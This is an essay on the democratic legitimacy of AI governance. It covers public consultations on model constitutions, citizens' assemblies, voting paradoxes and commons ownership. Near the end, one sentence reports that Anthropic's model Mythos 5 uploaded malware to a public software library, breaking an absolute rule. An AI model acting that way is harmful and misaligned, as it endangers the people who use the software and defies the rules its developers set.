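One view is that authority comes from the consent of those under it. David Hume objected in 1748 that living in a country is not consent if leaving is too hard. He compared it to staying on a ship after being carried aboard asleep, when the only way off is to jump into the sea. Rival chatbots make a user's consent more meaningful, because the user can refuse one company's terms and still have a chatbot. But people who never use a chatbot have not agreed to any company's terms.

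Another view is that a decision is legitimate if the procedure behind it was fair. The people it binds should have had an equal chance to influence it, heard the reasons for it, and been able to appeal. This explains why the losers of a fair election should accept the result. The view favours having many people make decisions, regardless of the number of developers.

On a third view, a body's legitimacy depends on its results. Airline passengers accept the authority of safety regulators they did not elect, largely because planes rarely crash. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore used Hong and Page's work on diverse problem solvers to argue that large, inclusive groups tend to decide well. If so, pooling judgement makes decisions more legitimate by making them better. But this argument has the same weaknesses as Hong and Page's theorem, and it favours a small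 group of experts wherever they decide better.

### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970) contains a well-known statement of it. Under this principle, a person in Nairobi might have a claim to a say in a San Francisco company's decisions if those decisions affect them.

The usual objection is that almost everything affects almost everyone. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that whom a decision affects depends on which options are considered, and that which options are considered depends on who is already deciding. To avoid this circularity, he thought, everyone whom any possible decision might affect should get a vote, which could mean the whole world voting on nearly everything. Being affected may also not be enough to justify a vote. In Robert Nozick's example, four men propose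 to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey answer the first objection by giving people influence in proportion to their stakes. This works fairly well for AI. A school's choice of software mainly concerns its teachers, pupils and parents, while a proposed data centre matters most to the people who would live beside it. Daly (2026) argues in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that both groups deserve a voice, and notes that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%. Everyone has a great deal at stake in how fast to develop systems that might cause a global catastrophe, so the principle supports consulting the whole world on that decision.

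### More developers do not mean more deciders

Having many developers does not guarantee that many people decide, so there are four arrangements to compare. In the table, a public mandate means that the people affected can vote on a developer's rules or choose someone to vote on their behalf.

| Arrangement | Users | People harmed who are not users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, no public say | Can use the model or go without | Can sue or lobby a government | One company's values reach everyone |
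| One developer, public mandate | Can vote | Can vote | Nobody can leave if the mandate fails |
| Many developers, no public say | Can switch | Can sue or lobby a government | Companies answer mainly to customers |
| Many developers, public mandate | Can vote and switch | Can vote | Rules are harder to enforce on everyone |

Townhall calls the free market "a different form of democracy", because companies learn from their customers what people want. Customers do restrain companies this way, but a market gives more votes to those who spend more and none to those who don't buy. Suppose an employer chooses among ten AI systems for screening job applicants. The applicants don't choose the system or its rules. If the system wrongly rejects some of them, its developer may lose no business as long as employers are satisfied. Daly similarly distinguishes freedom to choose among the options on a screen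 from influence over what those options are.

Daly also cites a Stanford report's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, writes that small groups at AI companies frequently set the rules for models behind closed doors. A new company adds competition, but another group of company insiders still sets the rules for its models.

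Still, many developers without a mandate give minorities a choice that a single developer with a mandate does not. A religious minority that dislikes the majority's rules for a public chatbot can look for another chatbot or build one from an open-weight model. Competition therefore protects minorities among users. Because a mandate protects people who are not users, only an arrangement with many developers and a mandate protects both groups.

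### What developers have done with public advice

The best-known attempt to let the public write a model's rules is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They then trained a small model on it. In tests, that model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and less biased.

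In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. One experiment with a small model is weak evidence for a general claim, but it shows that the method works technically. Anthropic also added one principle from the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution in 2024.

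Anthropic did not repeat the method for the 84-page constitution it published in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it, with comments from Claude and more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), reviewer Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic openly says the document does not flow "from the governed".

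Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine to test whether AI could help people agree. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the likely winner. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The study had 5,734 participants, all in Britain, and was not meant to change any law or model. People may agree on a well-worded statement and still disagree about what to do.

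Global Dialogues, which included the survey about other species, is an attempt to consult the public continuously. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*. It uses stratified sampling, which recruits set numbers of people from different groups, and AI tools for translation and discussion. It also uses "bridging" methods, which favour statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. The project describes a loop in which public input leads to shared norms, then to tests of models, and finally to changes in their behaviour. The last step depends on the developers, who have no obligation to take it.

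In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Most of their views matched the document, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they did not. But OpenAI wrote the questions and chose which changes to adopt.

| Exercise | Participants | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
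| Meta's forum on virtual reality (2022) | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | No public commitment to follow the results |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | A research model and one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs (2023) | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes for consulting the public |
| Meta's forums on generative AI (2023, 2024) | Over 1,000 each time | No public commitment to follow the results |
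| Anthropic's AI interviews (2025) | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Information about uses and hopes |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec (2025) | Over 1,000 worldwide | Some changes to the document |

*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a framework for evaluating how democratic AI decisions are, and distinguishes advisory processes from binding ones. All the exercises in the table were advisory, and no frontier developer is known to have promised in advance to follow the result of such an exercise.

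Even a promise to follow a vote can mean little if it depends on high turnout. From 2009, Facebook promised to follow the results of votes on its policies if at least 30% of its users took part. In 2012, about 669,000 people, less than 1% of users, voted on a set of changes, one of which would end the votes. Although 88% of voters opposed the changes, Facebook went ahead because turnout was too low.

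### Samples, agendas and categories

A consultation can be large without being representative. Landemore suggests using chatbots to consult the public, because several of them have about a billion users each. Suppose one chatbot's billion users make up an eighth of the world's population, and 40% of them want AI to slow down, compared with 70% of everyone else. The figure for the whole world would be about 66%, but a survey of all the chatbot's users would give 40%. A random sample of 1,000 people from around the world would be far more accurate.

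The AI that summarises the answers can add its own bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's, and some models appeared more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Using several models would help only if their biases differed.

Careful exercises can be too small to measure public opinion precisely. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law. A deliberative poll surveys people before and after they discuss a subject with balanced information, and this one used control groups to separate the effect of the discussion from other changes in opinion. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Even a perfectly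 random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. By June 2026, Colorado had repealed and replaced the law.

Organisers also have power over the result because they choose the question. A group of companies is funding and joining a public forum on AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future of AI Agents*, the forum will "improve product market fit" and build trust with users. Companies with those aims have much more reason to ask how an agent should behave when it shops for someone than to ask whether they should sell the agent. Letting participants add questions and call their own experts would reduce this problem.

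A deeper criticism is that consultation can collect many preferences and still impose a single worldview. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) calls this "ontological flattening". It happens when a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category, hides the disagreement, and gives the people affected no way to challenge the category itself.

In one of Mushkani's cases, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and inclusivity. People then compared pairs of images 37,710 times, and a majority vote decided which image in each pair was labelled preferred and which rejected for training. People favoured the new model's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might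 mean that the images were equally good, that the respondent was torn, or that a picture could not show what mattered. For example, someone who feels unwelcome in a square because of how the police behave there at night can't express that by choosing between two pictures of it.

Mushkani does not claim that such methods fail. The cases come from his own related studies and illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. Every consultation also has to fix some categories to reach a decision. He considers simplifying acceptable if its scope is limited, the organisers explain their choices and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or have the categories revised. By this standard, Collective Constitutional AI gave participants real influence over the content of the rules, but it did not let them decide whether a chatbot should exist, who should own it, or whether a list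 of principles was the right way to govern it.

### When majorities contradict each other

Even a representative group with full control of the agenda may have no consistent view. Suppose three panellists must decide whether to release a model and agree to do so only if it is both safe and useful.

| Panellist | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
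| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panellist's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not. Most panellists think the model is safe and most think it is useful, yet most oppose releasing it. If the developer asked what to fix, the panel could not name a fault that most of its members saw.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule does not solve it. When a group judges connected statements such as "safe", "useful" and "safe and useful", no method can meet all of these conditions:

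- It works for every consistent combination of individual judgements.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It decides each statement by the same rule, using only the members' judgements on that statement.
- Its results are always complete and consistent.

The panel therefore has to give something up, usually the requirement to treat all statements alike. It can vote on safety and usefulness and derive the decision from the results, or it can vote only on release. Suppose each panellist is right about each question 70% of the time and all their judgements are independent. If a model is useful but unsafe, voting on the two questions releases it 17% of the time, compared with 11% for a direct vote on release. If the model is both safe and useful, the figures are 61% and 49%. Voting on the questions gives the developer reasons for the decision, but a direct vote is better if releasing a dangerous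 model is much worse than delaying a good one.

"The group's view" is therefore whatever the members' judgements produce under a particular procedure, and it doesn't exist until the group chooses one. Whoever picks the procedure after seeing the judgements can pick the outcome, so the panel should agree on a procedure before anyone sees them. A constitution for AI can have the same problem. If people vote on each principle separately, every principle may win a majority even though most people would reject the whole document.

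### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) proposes giving ordinary people a role in slowing AI down. It describes two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying China would win if the United States slowed down.

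Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. The stag is a safe, shared pace of development, and the hare is a temporary lead. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence in the others. Many people instead see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

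Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of five developers, racing is worth 6, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. Each developer should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all four others will. That chance is 66% if each of the others is independently 90% likely to slow down, but 52% if each is 85% likely, so a small drop in trust can switch every developer from slowing down to racing.

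Landemore and Tang conclude that the developers need assurance, not a world government. That requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides trust. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could verify some of this. But the companies would engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company would have reason to doubt the evaluators, and a rival government would have even more. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

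The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government believes that leading while others hold back is worth 12 instead of 6, it will race no matter how much it trusts them. President Trump's talk of winning suggests that he sees the race this way. An assembly might change such beliefs over time by giving both publics the same evidence, but being a credible witness would not be enough.

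An assembly is also better suited to judging how much risk is acceptable than to checking whether a company has broken an agreement. Randomly chosen citizens are hard to bribe in advance because nobody knows who will serve, but they couldn't interpret a computer's records without expert inspectors, whom either government could refuse to admit. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly set limits on officials' emergency powers before a crisis and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, neither of which would require it to act quickly.

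In August, Landemore had proposed a broader consultation about what AI is for, in three stages. Chatbots would first gather views from around the world, producing a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. If time allowed, national assemblies and referendums would lead to a global assembly that could amend or replace it. As with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, no court would enforce the constitution, but governments that ignored it might damage their reputations or lose access to joint research.

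She acknowledges that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because those corrections often took more than a century and came through legislatures and courts, which the companies' chatbots would not provide. A permanent global assembly might help. Tech Policy Press's *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* reports that one began in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others.

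Other designs would give citizens direct power over developers. In an article on Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and John Tasioulas suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly supplement or replace OpenAI's appointed board. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using the US government's buying power. After three months of training, a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. Developers, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. A company could ignore all three selected constitutions, but it would lose access to federal contracts that required one.

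Nobody has tried Frazier's plan, but its use of contracts is sensible because, as he notes in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026), regulating what a model's constitution contains runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The plan would still leave foreigners without a vote, and officials would compile much of the council's training material. Controlling the text also doesn't give full control of the model. Frazier calls such constitutions very effective, but Harvard Gazette describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software library, arguably breaking one of its constitution's absolute rules. A council would therefore need to see how models behave as well as what their constitutions contain.

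### Owning AI in common

An assembly gives the public a say over companies that somebody else owns, whereas common ownership would let the people who contribute to an AI system, or depend on it, govern it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents this as an alternative to both private ownership and rule by a state regulator. People could share data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy. Existing examples include data cooperatives and BigScience, an international collaboration that trained open language models on a public supercomputer.

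The proposal rests on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people would ruin any resource they shared, because each user gains the full benefit of taking more and bears only part of the harm. Ostrom showed that his argument applies to resources open to everyone, and that communities with their own rules have sustained some shared resources for centuries. She identified eight principles that such communities tend to follow. The table applies them to an imaginary group of hospitals that train a diagnostic model together.

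| Principle | In the hospitals' case |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of members and of the records they share |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Hospitals contribute according to their size and use |
| Collective choice | Those who work under the rules can change them |
| Monitoring | Auditors answer to the members |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning for a first breach, exclusion for repeated ones |
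| Conflict resolution | A quick, cheap way to settle disputes |
| Right to organise | Governments recognise the group's authority |
| Nested organisation | Local groups belong to a national one |

Garrido-Merchán argues that a model needs such rules even though copying it does not use it up, because there is limited capacity to check data, host the model and keep it up to date, and people can benefit without contributing. He also acknowledges that very few organisations have enough computing power to train a frontier model, and that companies may call a product open while keeping control of it.

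Commons ownership has a strong claim to legitimacy among members, who have consented and share in decisions, but a weaker one among everyone else. A fishing community's rules mostly concern its own fishery, but a model can harm people far outside the group that owns it, and clear membership boundaries exclude those people from its decisions. Sanctions also work less well. A village can stop someone from fishing, but a hospital that leaves with a copy of the model can keep using it. Common ownership therefore suits specialised systems whose users bear most of the risk, and a dangerous model would still need outside regulation even if it were commonly owned.

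### Whether elections are enough

Many people think elected governments already provide the legitimacy these schemes are meant to provide. Townhall argues that the American founders deliberately filtered democracy through representatives, and that a society that voted on every invention would stop advancing because fear would usually win. This is a reasonable objection to referendums on each new model, but not to laws on AI, which representatives would write.

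A better argument for relying on legislatures is that all adult citizens can vote for them, and voters can remove members who decide badly. Legislators also have to weigh AI against schools, defence and other public concerns. Nobody can vote out a randomly chosen member of an assembly, and most people will never have the chance to serve in one. If an assembly and an elected parliament disagreed about AI, the parliament would normally have the better claim to decide.

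However, elections give weak guidance on any single subject. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. The polls don't make that decision illegitimate, since they used different wording and representatives may overrule public opinion. But few people voted for Trump mainly because of his views on AI, so the election hardly settles the matter. An American election also can't give consent for people in other countries.

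Assemblies can fill part of this gap if governments commit to responding. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and parliament called a referendum in 2018, in which voters approved the change by 66% to 34%. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. Weinberg (2026) warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI, so an early assembly on AI might do well to rely mainly on human facilitators.

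Assemblies also disband, so someone else has to keep pressing for their recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and too little on lasting publics. Trade unions, parties and patients' groups can follow a bill for years and punish politicians who abandon it. A legislature could help them by promising in advance to vote on an assembly's recommendations within six months and to publish its reasons for rejecting any. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, but people would notice if they ignored the advice.
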